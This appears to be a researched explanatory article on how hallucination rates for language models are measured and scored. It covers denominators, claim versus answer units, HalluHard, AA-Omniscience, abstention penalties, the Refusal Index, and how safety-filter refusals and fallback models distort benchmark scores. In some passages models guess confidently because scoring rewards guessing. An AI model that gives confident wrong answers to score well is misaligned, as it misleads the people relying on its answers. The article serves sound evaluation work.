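Published hallucination rates for versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 include 1.4%, 40% and 81%. The software company Vectara measured the 1.4%, reported in TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did*, by checking output against a supplied document. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the model got 40% of short factual questions wrong without web access. In AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues calculated the 81% by dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not get right. These figures don't contradict each other, because the evaluators counted different errors or divided by different totals.

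### Decisions before the test

An evaluator has five things to settle before the test starts.

1. Choose the kind of error. A wrong heating value for coke is false whatever documents the system had, and a reference answer or a web search will expose it. To find statements that a supplied document does not support, the grader has to read the document, and to find invented sources, the grader has to look for each one. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* includes a test of legal work, Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, in which a finished task scores zero if it contains a material hallucination, however good the rest is.

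2. Choose the unit, which can be a single claim, a whole answer or a conversation. A biography with one false date among 40 statements has an error rate of 2.5% by claims and 100% by answers.

3. Choose the questions. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, used 3,000 questions that models should be unable to answer, or very unlikely to. They concern invented things, events after the model's training, obscure facts and values missing from a supplied document. The mix matters. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, found that models were more likely to abstain on invented artworks and research papers than on real but little-known ones, where they tended to guess. A test made up only of invented things would therefore make most models look more careful than they are.

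4. Fix the tools and the instructions. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test that removed the images from questions about images. GPT-5.2 Thinking answered anyway in 88.8% of cases when the prompt set a strict output format, and in 54% when the format was looser. Reasoning effort belongs here too: OpenAI's scores for GPT-6 Astra, some of which it later changed, were the best at any effort setting, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026).

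5. Choose the denominator.

### Three denominators

Suppose a system gives *c* correct answers, *p* partly correct ones and *i* incorrect ones, and abstains *a* times. Evaluators commonly use one of these rates:

Rate over all questions = *i* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

Rate over attempted questions = *i* / (*c* + *p* + *i*)

Rate over non-correct responses = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gave Claude Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model was wrong on about 22% of the questions. It abstained or gave a partial answer on the other 10%. Its hallucination rate was 22% over all questions, 24% over attempted questions (22 out of 90) and 69% over responses that were not correct (22 out of 32).

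Artificial Analysis gives Gemini 4 Carbon a net score of 54 and reports that 11% of its non-correct responses were wrong. If *c* and *i* are the percentages of all responses that were right and wrong, then *c* − *i* = 54 and *i* = 0.11 × (100 − *c*), so about 59% were right and 5% were wrong. The table adds three OpenAI models on SimpleQA, for which OpenAI published the shares directly.

| Model and test | Right | Wrong (rate over all questions) | Neither | Rate over attempted questions | Rate over non-correct responses |
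|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 7% | 11% |
| gpt-5-thinking, SimpleQA | 55% | 40% | 5% | 42% | 89% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini, SimpleQA | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% | 33% |
| o4-mini, SimpleQA | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% | 99% |

The AA-Omniscience rows are approximate. The published scores are whole numbers, so rounding alone means Fable 5.1's 69% could be anything from 65% to 73%. The number of partial answers is also missing, which affects only the rate over attempted questions. If all of the remaining 10% were partial answers, that rate would be 22% for Fable 5.1 instead of 24%.

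Which of the two GPT-5 models has the lower hallucination rate depends on the denominator. The smaller model's rate is lower over all questions (26% against 40%) and over non-correct responses (33% against 89%), because it abstained on half the test. But when it did answer, it was wrong more than half the time, compared with 42% for the larger model. The written description of a rate doesn't always make clear which denominator the evaluator used. OpenAI describes SimpleQA as measuring accuracy on attempted answers, but in a later OpenAI article the right, wrong and abstained shares for two of these models add up to 100%, so the denominator must be all questions.

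Each rate suits a different user. The rate over all questions is for someone who wants to know how often a question will produce a falsehood, while someone who already has an answer needs the rate over attempted questions. The rate over non-correct responses describes what the system does when it can't produce the right answer, which is useful to a developer who plans to send those questions to a search tool.

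The last rate, the share of non-correct responses that are wrong answers, is also the easiest to misread, because a lower rate does not make a system a better source of facts. A system that answers 99 of 100 questions correctly and one incorrectly has a rate of 100%. A system that answers 40 correctly and 30 incorrectly and abstains on 30 has a rate of 50%, although it gives 30 times as many wrong answers. On the original AA-Omniscience by Jackson and colleagues, the model with the lowest rate in September 2026 was MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about one billion parameters. Its rate was 1%, so nearly all its non-correct responses were abstentions or partial answers. Fable 5.1, which had the highest accuracy on the list (67%) and a net score of 43, had a rate of about 73%.

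The denominator also shrinks as models improve. Fable 5.1 failed to give a correct answer to about 960 of the 3,000 questions in v1.1. For a model with 95% accuracy, the denominator would be only 150, and a rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

A net score can also be mistaken for a measure of hallucination. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of 4%, against 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, but Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the least likely to hallucinate because it had the highest net score. Argon's net score was no higher than 46, which means it got fewer than half the questions right, and Carbon scored higher because it answered more questions correctly.

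### How AA-Omniscience works

Jackson and colleagues used a language-model agent to write the original 6,000 questions from authoritative sources. The questions cover 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering, and each has one short answer, such as a name or a number. The agent revised or removed questions that were ambiguous or depended on one particular text. For example, it changed a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law to one about a Privy Council case decided in 2020, and it discarded a question about the date of the last change to the Python 3.13 documentation. Testing the questions on models from many companies ensured that the final set was hard.

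The models get no documents or tools. The prompt tells them that abstaining is better than being wrong and that they should answer only if they are confident. A grading model then labels each reply. The net score penalises guessing, but Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that abstained on everything would score 0, enough for fourth place among the 36 models in their first results.

In those first results, from November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led with a net score of 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led on the original version with 44. A grading change in August slightly raised scores (Artificial Analysis, 2026), but this is still a large improvement in under a year.

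It also meant that many questions had become too easy to tell the best models apart. For v1.1, launched in October 2026, Artificial Analysis filtered out such saturated questions, along with the 600 that it had published. It also added new questions and corrected ambiguous or faulty ones, which left 3,000. Most models' net scores fell, and Artificial Analysis attributes this to the new question set and not to any decline in the models. (Fable 5.1 went the other way, from 43 to 46, so the new and corrected questions must have mattered as well.)

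A made-up example shows why removing easy questions has this effect. A model gets 680 of 1,000 questions right and 220 wrong, and abstains on 100. The evaluator then removes 300 questions that every model gets right.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68% | 54% |
| Net score | 46 | 23 |
| Rate over all questions | 22% | 31% |
| Rate over attempted questions | 24% | 37% |
| Rate over non-correct responses | 69% | 69% |

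The model is the same, but its net score has halved. Only the rate over non-correct responses does not change, because the removed questions were never in its denominator. This is an advantage for a test whose owner regularly replaces the easy questions, though adding harder questions can still change the rate.

### Claims, answers and conversations

A long answer has more chances to contain an error. If each claim has a probability *e* of being false, and errors are independent, the probability that an answer with *n* claims contains at least one is:

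1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

If *e*, the error rate per claim, is 2% and errors are independent, the chance that an answer contains at least one false claim is 2% for one claim, 18% for ten and 64% for 50. Real errors tend to cluster, since a model that confuses two people with the same name will get several facts wrong at once. Among 100 answers of ten claims each, 20 false claims could be spread over 20 answers or concentrated in two. The rate per claim is 2% in both cases, but the share of answers with at least one false claim can be anywhere from 2% to 20%.

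OpenAI reports both units for prompts that resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The figures below come from the chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* in the GPT-5 system card.

| Model | Claims with an error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
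| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The error rate of gpt-5-thinking was 65% lower than o3's when measured by claims and 78% lower when measured by answers. These rates differ in severity as well as unit, because the claim rate includes minor errors and the answer rate counts only answers with a major error. Based on the chart, gpt-5-thinking made about one false claim in every three answers, but only about one answer in 21 had a major error. Most of its errors must have been minor or concentrated in a few answers, and the chart doesn't show which.

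According to Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%*, the charts in OpenAI's next update, four months later, showed errors in 0.8% of claims and 5.8% of answers for GPT-5.2 Thinking, and in 1.1% of claims and 7.3% of answers for GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* explains that claim rates are far lower because most responses contain many claims. But since August, GPT-5 Thinking's claim rate had fallen from 4.5% to 1.1%, while its answer rate had risen from 4.8% to 7.3%. Either the test must have changed or the model itself, since OpenAI uses the latest versions of older models for comparison. Within the newer test, the claim rate fell by about a quarter between the two models, from 1.1% to 0.8%. Comparing GPT-5.2's 0.8% with the original 4.5% would wrongly suggest a drop of more than 80%.

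A claim rate needs two further rules. One is how to average across answers. For example, a model might give ten answers, one with 50 claims, ten of them false, and nine with five claims each, all true. Pooling the claims gives 10 false out of 95, or 11%. Averaging the rates of the individual answers gives 2%. Pooling lets a few long answers dominate the result, while averaging gives a one-line answer as much weight as an essay.

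The evaluator must also decide how to count claims that nobody can settle. In one of its tests of long answers, OpenAI had the grader mark each claim as true, false or unsure. If ten claims in 100 are false and 20 are unsure, the rate is 10% over all claims, 12.5% if the evaluator drops the unsure ones and 30% if they count as errors. A model can also lower its rate by padding its answers with obvious truths. Reporting the number of correct claims per answer helps to reveal this, as does checking the same number of claims from every answer.

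If the unit is a conversation, errors accumulate over several answers. If each of three independent answers had a 10% chance of containing an error, 27% of conversations would contain at least one. In practice the answers aren't independent, because the model's earlier mistakes are part of the input for its later answers.

### HalluHard

Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard to test long answers over several turns. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After each of the first two answers, another language model writes a follow-up question based on the conversation, so every conversation has three answers. Each prompt includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

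For the three fields other than programming, the procedure is as follows.

1. Take 100 of the opening questions in each field and run the conversations.
2. Extract the checkable claims from each answer and sample five of them, for up to 1,500 claims per field.
3. Search for the cited source and retrieve its full text, including PDF files.
4. Check whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.
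5. Divide the hallucinated claims by all the claims that the judge could verify.

Programming answers rarely have sources to cite, so a judge model reads the whole answer. It marks the answer as hallucinated if any installation command, import or function call refers to something that doesn't exist.

The results below are for models that were current when the paper came out in February 2026.

| Field and unit | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search |
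|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases, claims | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research questions, claims | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines, claims | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming, answers | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Web search substantially lowered both averages, but it made no clear difference to GPT-5.2 Thinking on legal cases or to Opus 4.5 on programming. It helped most with invented sources. On research questions, the share of claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Search did much less to reduce claims that the cited source did not support, which still made up 29.5% of claims for Opus 4.5 and 51.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Fan and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the models could not open PDF files, the main format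 for many papers.

In the fields that required citations, hallucination rates rose in later turns. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers reappeared later in the conversation. In programming the rate fell, apparently because the follow-up questions narrowed to a single function or bug. More reasoning had mixed effects. On legal cases, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high, while Opus 4.5's rate stayed around 45% at every setting.

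A claim counts as a hallucination if the cited paper doesn't contain it, even if the claim is true, so the 60% for Opus 4.5 does not mean that 60% of its statements were false. The average also mixes percentages of claims with percentages of answers, and a single bad function call is enough for an answer to count as hallucinated. The effective sample is smaller than 1,500 because the claims come from only 100 conversations, in which errors repeat. For a rate of 30%, the standard error would be 1.2 points if every claim were independent and 4.6 points if the claims in each conversation were either all hallucinated or all not. The two-point gap between GPT-5.2 Thinking's legal results with and without search is well within that range.

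### Faults of hallucination test sets

Many test sets contain questions chosen because models get them wrong. This makes sense for comparing strong models, but it raises the hallucination rate. *HalluWorld* includes a hard subset of 12 combinations of level and text format, each chosen because at least five models had hallucination rates of 20% or more on it. The best model, o3, had a mean rate of 15.5% on this subset.

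Selecting questions because a model got them wrong can also exaggerate its error rate. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of missing any question, purely at random, and an evaluator keeps only the 200 questions out of 1,000 that it missed. Its error rate on those 200 is 100% by construction, but it would miss only about 40 of them on a second try. Real errors are more persistent than this, but chance still accounts for part of any such rate. The selection also favours models that weren't used to choose the questions, since nobody picked the questions for those models' mistakes. An evaluator can reduce the problem by choosing questions from one set of runs and scoring every model on new runs.

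Wrong reference answers matter more as models improve. Fan and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are wrong, and an accuracy of 95.1% for GPT-5 Thinking with web search. Faulty reference answers could account for more than half of the 4.9% of questions that the model failed. The grading model also makes mistakes. On a test like this, apparent hallucinations need to be checked by hand before comparing rates as close as 4% and 5%.

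Reference answers can also go out of date, and a system with web access will then lose marks for giving the current answer. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) avoids a fixed set of questions by drawing new ones from a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relations between them. A typical prompt requests a 200-word overview of Robin Williams that includes his occupation, place of birth and children. The subjects are drawn at random and may be famous or obscure, so the benchmark adjusts accuracy for each question's estimated difficulty. Its fact check marks both missing and false facts as incorrect, so a reader who wants to know how often a model asserts falsehoods would have to separate the two.

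Contamination means a model has seen the test questions in training. It can then recite the answers, and its hallucination rate on the test will be lower than on similar questions it has not seen. For this reason, Artificial Analysis keeps most of its questions private and dropped the published ones from v1.1. It also released a new public set. Across 86 models, the average net score was 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, which shows that the two sets are about equally hard. The comparison is only weak evidence against contamination, because it dates from the launch, when models had little chance to have trained on the new public questions. If later models do much better on the public questions, contamination will be the likely explanation.

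Even a test without these faults measures a rate only for its own questions and conditions. AA-Omniscience prompts encourage abstention, which most users' prompts do not, and HalluHard prompts require citations from models that may have no way to look anything up. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly explains that error rates on its hardest safety prompts do not represent average traffic, because those prompts come from cases that earlier models handled badly.

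An evaluator can still use the rate from a hard test to help estimate the rate in ordinary use if they know how often users ask hard questions. If a system is wrong on 40% of obscure questions and 2% of the rest, and 5% of users' questions are obscure, the overall rate is 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 2%, or 3.9%. The obscure questions would account for about half of all errors. This estimate is reliable only if the obscure questions in the test resemble the ones users ask.

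Where possible, it is better to check the answers to a random sample of real questions from the intended users. Estimating a low rate precisely requires a large sample. If five of 500 answers contain an error, the observed rate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.3% to 2.3%.

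## Scoring abstentions and refusals

A test that counts only right answers gives a system no reason to abstain. If the system has a chance *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing gives a higher average score whenever *p* is above zero. This is true even of guessing a stranger's birthday, where the chance of being right is about one in 365.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026; preprint 2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The scores below are points per 100 questions, with one point for each right answer, nothing for an abstention and a deduction for each wrong answer.

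| System | Right | Wrong | Abstained | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −4.8 | −46.4 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −56.2 | −209.8 |
| A system that always abstains | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, o4-mini ranks first, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. Kalai and colleagues then told both models that only correct answers would earn credit. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. For every hundred questions, it attempted about 62 more than before and got about six more right. Most of its earlier abstentions were therefore sensible, but they had kept it from ranking first on accuracy.

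### The penalty for a wrong answer

If a wrong answer costs *L* points, the average score from answering is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *L* / (1 + *L*). An evaluator who wants answering to pay only above some confidence *t* should therefore set the penalty at:

*L* = *t* / (1 − *t*)

For a confidence threshold of *t* = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75 / 0.25, or 3. A system with an 80% chance of being right then gains an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering. At 75% it gains nothing, and at 60% it loses 0.6 points. A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, as in the net score of AA-Omniscience, and a threshold of 90% needs a penalty of 9. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a penalty of one third is only enough to reduce the average score from blind guessing to zero.

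The evaluator can get the same result by rewarding abstention. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention *t* and a wrong answer 0, answering again pays only when *p* is above *t*. On this scale, the gain over a system that always abstains is easy to calculate:

gain = coverage × (accuracy on attempted questions − *t*)

With *t* = 0.75, a system that attempts 40% of the questions and gets 85% of those right gains 0.4 × (0.85 − 0.75) = 0.04 points per question.

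The choice of *t* depends on how much harm an error would do, so mathematics alone cannot determine it. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less damage than inventing the capacity limit of a lift.

### Why a calibrated base model can still hallucinate

The way answers are scored explains why later training may not remove hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues also explain why pretraining, in which a model only learns to continue text, produces hallucinations even if that text contains no errors.

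Their proof compares writing with a simpler task, deciding whether a statement is valid. Take a set of plausible statements, of which *V* are valid and *E* are errors. Half the items in the test are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are random errors. A language model can do this task if the evaluator labels a statement valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*. The share of errors in the text that the model writes is then bounded from below:

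error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − *V* / *E* − δ

The ratio *V*/*E* is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, is a weak measure of calibration error. It is the difference between the share of statements above the cutoff in the training text and their share in the model's output. Standard pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If both terms are negligible and the model misclassifies 10% of the items, at least 20% of what it writes will be errors.

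A well-calibrated model can still hallucinate. Suppose the training text never gives a person's date of birth. Sentences that start with "She was born on" nearly always continue with a date, so a well-calibrated model spreads its probability over 365 dates, with about 0.3% on each. But when the model writes the sentence, it has to pick one date, and it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. It could avoid the error by always writing "I don't know", but the training text rarely continues that way, so δ would be large.

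For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the hallucination rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This follows from Alan Turing's statistical result that the share of items seen exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. It also fits with models rarely getting capital cities wrong, since texts mention them often.

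The bound doesn't explain every hallucination. Most publications are mentioned several times, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database does. The bound also applies only to models that have only been pretrained. Later training can teach a model to abstain. The model is then no longer calibrated in the sense used in the proof, so the bound doesn't make hallucinations inevitable in a finished assistant.

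### Stating the penalty in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards in mid-2025 and found that nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores answers to real user requests on a ten-point scale. An abstention would probably get 3 or 4 points, fewer than the 5 or 6 for a fair answer that contains factual errors.

Humanity's Last Exam, one of the ten, also reports calibration error, which doesn't measure hallucination. A model that answers every question wrongly, with 0% confidence in each answer, has a calibration error of zero.

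They propose an "open rubric", which states the scoring rule in the prompt. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, as students do in exams. They argue that the main benchmarks should adopt this, because developers can ignore a separate hallucination test if doing well on it lowers their scores on the widely quoted ones.

The test of this idea used a simple method for reducing hallucinations. The model answers each question twice and abstains if its two answers disagree. The table shows average scores per question on SimpleQA.

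| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Same, with the check | Penalty of 1, rule stated | Same, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer judged on accuracy would leave it out. With a stated penalty of 1, it improved every score. The penalty alone was enough to produce this reversal, because the check still helped all four models when the prompt didn't mention the penalty. In that condition, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28, for example. Kalai and colleagues also report that the check helps under an open rubric with no penalty, but there the model picks the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

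With a penalty of 1 and no check, stating the rule raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. The models also abstained more as the stated threshold rose, with one exception, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

### Do models follow a stated threshold?

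An open rubric works as intended only if the model compares its chance of being right with the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on 12 versions of four small open models with three to eight billion parameters, using questions with short factual answers. Some prompts used the wording of Kalai and colleagues, and others added an instruction to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain". The figures are the average shares of questions on which the models abstained.

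| Prompt | No rule | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.75 | *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Stating a rule and adding the extra line each made the models abstain more, but raising the threshold did not. With the original wording, abstention fell by about five percentage points as the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9. Other wordings at a threshold of 0.75 produced abstention rates from 9% to 55%, and the highest came from a line that allowed abstention without mentioning any threshold.

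Average rates could hide some sensible decisions, so Moon also looked at individual questions. A model that declines a question at one threshold should not answer it at a higher one, unless the threshold changes its confidence in its answer. With the original wording, the models broke this rule on 13.5% of questions on average, and one version broke it on 40%.

The models might have failed because they didn't know how likely they were to be right, so in another test Moon gave them that probability, along with a possible answer and a threshold. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.037. This result is harder to interpret because some models gave considerable weight to their own opinion of the answer as well as to the supplied probability.

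Larger models may do better. Moon's experiments went up to 32 billion parameters, well below the size of the commercial models that Kalai and colleagues tested, and one of the 32-billion-parameter models scored above zero at a penalty of 3. Moon also cites work by Kumaran and colleagues in which large models abstained more as the threshold rose but did not follow it exactly. GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when told to answer whenever its confidence was above 10%. A high abstention rate under an open rubric is therefore weak evidence that a model follows the rule. To test whether it does, an evaluator needs to ask the same questions under at least two thresholds, with all other wording unchanged.

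Results also depend on what counts as an abstention. A grading model classified 20% of one model's replies as abstentions, while a rule that searched the first sentence for a phrase such as "I don't know" found 1%. The grading model also counted replies that never committed to an answer. The gap was unusually large for this model, but even a small gap matters when wrong answers carry a penalty of 3, because relabelling a wrong answer as an abstention adds three points.

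### Applying the threshold from outside

The evaluator can collect a confidence for each answer and discard the answers below the threshold, instead of relying on the model to follow a rule. Moon did this with P(True), the probability a model gives to its own answer being true, after correcting these probabilities using questions with known answers.

| Threshold | Coverage, "I abstain" line | Accuracy | Coverage, outside threshold | Accuracy |
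|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

The outside threshold was clearly better at *t* = 0.5, where it let the models answer many more questions at an acceptable accuracy. At higher values of *t*, the score differences were small or uncertain. The outside threshold also needed a correction fitted on the same kind of question it was applied to. When Moon fitted the correction on trivia questions and applied it to PopQA, a set that includes many obscure subjects, the models answered 29% of the questions at *t* = 0.75 and scored worse than if they had always abstained.

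Training a model to decide whether to abstain proved fragile. Moon trained one model to abstain according to the threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, it answered only 1% of questions, but asking it to reply in a few words raised this to more than 93%.

An evaluator who collects confidences can also score every threshold from a single run. Suppose the system answers whenever its confidence *p* exceeds *t*, on the scale where abstaining earns *t*. Its average gain over abstaining, across all thresholds from 0 to 1, is *p* − *p*²/2 for a right answer and −*p*²/2 for a wrong one. This is half the reward that Wu and colleagues used to train calibrated confidence, so a system again does best by stating its true chance of being right.

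### Error against coverage

A curve of error against coverage shows how the error rate changes as a system abstains more. To draw it, the evaluator sorts the answers by confidence, keeps the most confident ones, and plots the share of those that are wrong against the share kept. The 100 answers used earlier to calculate calibration error give three points on the curve.

| Keep answers with stated confidence of at least | Coverage | Wrong among kept answers | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 3 |
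|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 25% | 20 | 0 |
| 70% | 70% | 31% | 26 | −18 |
| 50% | 100% | 37% | 26 | −48 |

If the confidence scores carried no information, the error would be about 37% at every coverage. If they ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, the error would be zero up to a coverage of 63% and then rise to 37% at full coverage. This system is much closer to the first case.

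The curve depends only on the order of the confidences, but choosing a point on it requires calibration. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses 9 points, the system should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. It would then give the 40 answers in which it has 95% confidence. Ten of these are wrong, so it would score 30 − 90 = −60.

Some evaluators summarise the curve by the area under it, where lower is better. The area also shrinks when accuracy rises, so it doesn't measure discrimination alone.

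A system that decides for itself when to abstain, without stating a confidence, provides only one pair of coverage and error values per run. In the first run by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5-mini had an error of 57% at 37% coverage, and o4-mini had an error of 79% at 97% coverage. This comparison doesn't show which model can answer more questions correctly, because GPT-5-mini might have had a lower error only because it skipped the hard questions. When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini had an error of 78% at 98.5% coverage, and o4-mini had an error of 80% at 99.6% coverage. The two models can answer about the same number of questions correctly, and most of the original difference in error came from GPT-5-mini abstaining more often.

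### The Refusal Index

*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure of how well a model chooses when to abstain (the paper says "refuse"), regardless of how often it abstains. The measure, called the Refusal Index, is the rank correlation between a model's chance of abstaining on a question and its chance of getting that question wrong. It is 1 if the model is always more likely to abstain on questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if the two are unrelated.

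Measuring those chances directly would take many runs, so Pan and colleagues estimate the index from two.

1. Ask all the questions and allow the model to abstain.
2. Repeat the questions on which it abstained, with a prompt that requires an answer.
3. Count how many questions fall into each combination of abstaining or not and being right or wrong.
4. Find the correlation that would produce these counts, assuming that abstaining and being wrong each occur when a hidden score passes a cutoff and that the two scores follow a joint bell curve.

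Suppose a model abstains on 50 of 100 questions. When it has to answer those, it gets 40 wrong, while it got only ten of the other 50 wrong. Since each cutoff splits the questions in half, a standard formula gives the correlation ρ between the hidden scores:

share abstained and wrong = 1/4 + arcsin(ρ) / 2π

The share is 0.40, so ρ is 0.81. Converting this to a rank correlation with (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2) gives a Refusal Index of 0.80. If the model had got 30 of the 50 abstained questions and 20 of the others wrong, the index would be 0.30. If it had got the same number wrong in each group, the index would be 0.

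Pan and colleagues used prompts that made four models more or less cautious on SimpleQA. The index varied by about 8% of its average between prompts, compared with 19% for accuracy on attempted questions and 46% for a score with a small penalty. It also had a correlation of 0.85 with a measure that needs much more computation, based on 100 samples per question. Over 16 models from 2024 and 2025, accuracy explained less than a quarter of the variation in the index. Claude models had the highest values, while the Gemini and GPT-4.1 models did worse than expected from their accuracy.

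The index varies with the kind of question. Across five models, it averaged 0.48 on questions drawn from Wikipedia but 0.32 on a mixture in which half the questions came with a document that lacked the answer. Model rankings by the index were also less consistent across tests than rankings by accuracy, unless Pan and colleagues first removed the effects of accuracy and abstention rates.

One pair of runs will always fit the bell-curve assumption exactly, so testing the assumption takes several runs with different abstention rates. The index also doesn't reflect how often a model abstains. A model that answers 5% of questions can have the same index as one that answers 95%, so a report also needs to give coverage. The index measures self-knowledge only if the model declines because it might be wrong. If, for safety reasons, it declines biology questions it could have answered, its index will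 fall even though its self-knowledge is no worse.

### Refusals in capability tests

Safety refusals cause a larger problem when a test is meant to measure what a system can do. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that screened each prompt for topics such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, a flagged prompt never reached Fable 5. Anthropic's apps sent it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Developers who connected their own software got a refusal unless they turned on the same fallback.

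*Claude Fable 5* (2026), by the independent testing company Vals AI, reports a score of 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, with Opus 4.8 answering the questions the model refused. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56% and the model dropped from second place to 94th. The average over the company's main set of tests hardly changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%, so a reader who saw only the average would have missed this drop.

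Together, the two GPQA scores show roughly how often the filter stopped a question. The 37.6-percentage-point difference between them must come from questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly, and one model or the other answered another 6.8% of the questions incorrectly. The filter therefore stopped between 37.6% and 44.4% of the questions, and Fable 5 answered at least 89% of the rest correctly. The 55.56% score is a fair measure of what a user without the fallback would get, but a very poor measure of Fable 5's scientific knowledge.

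Evaluators also report fallback in different ways. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Opus 4.8 took over in about 8% of the tasks in its main index. For Fable 5.1, the next version, Artificial Analysis reported that fallback models produced about 4% of the output tokens. These figures don't show that fallback became half as common, because the first is a share of tasks and the second is a share of tokens, to which tasks with short answers add very little.

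Counting refusals as failures can be seriously misleading in tests of whether a model is dangerous. OpenAI reports that when the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested GPT-5, the safeguarded model refused every prompt in the agent tasks and so would have scored zero. A "helpful-only" version scored 0.975 out of 1 on one of those tasks. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* explains that such versions have no external safeguards and have not learned to refuse.

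Testing a helpful-only version is often the best way to measure dangerous capability, but that version differs from the ordinary model in more than how often it refuses. On a test of knowledge about human pathogens, where refusals were rare or absent, the ordinary GPT-5 scored 53.7% and the helpful-only version scored 42.9%, so testing only the helpful-only version would have underestimated the ordinary model.

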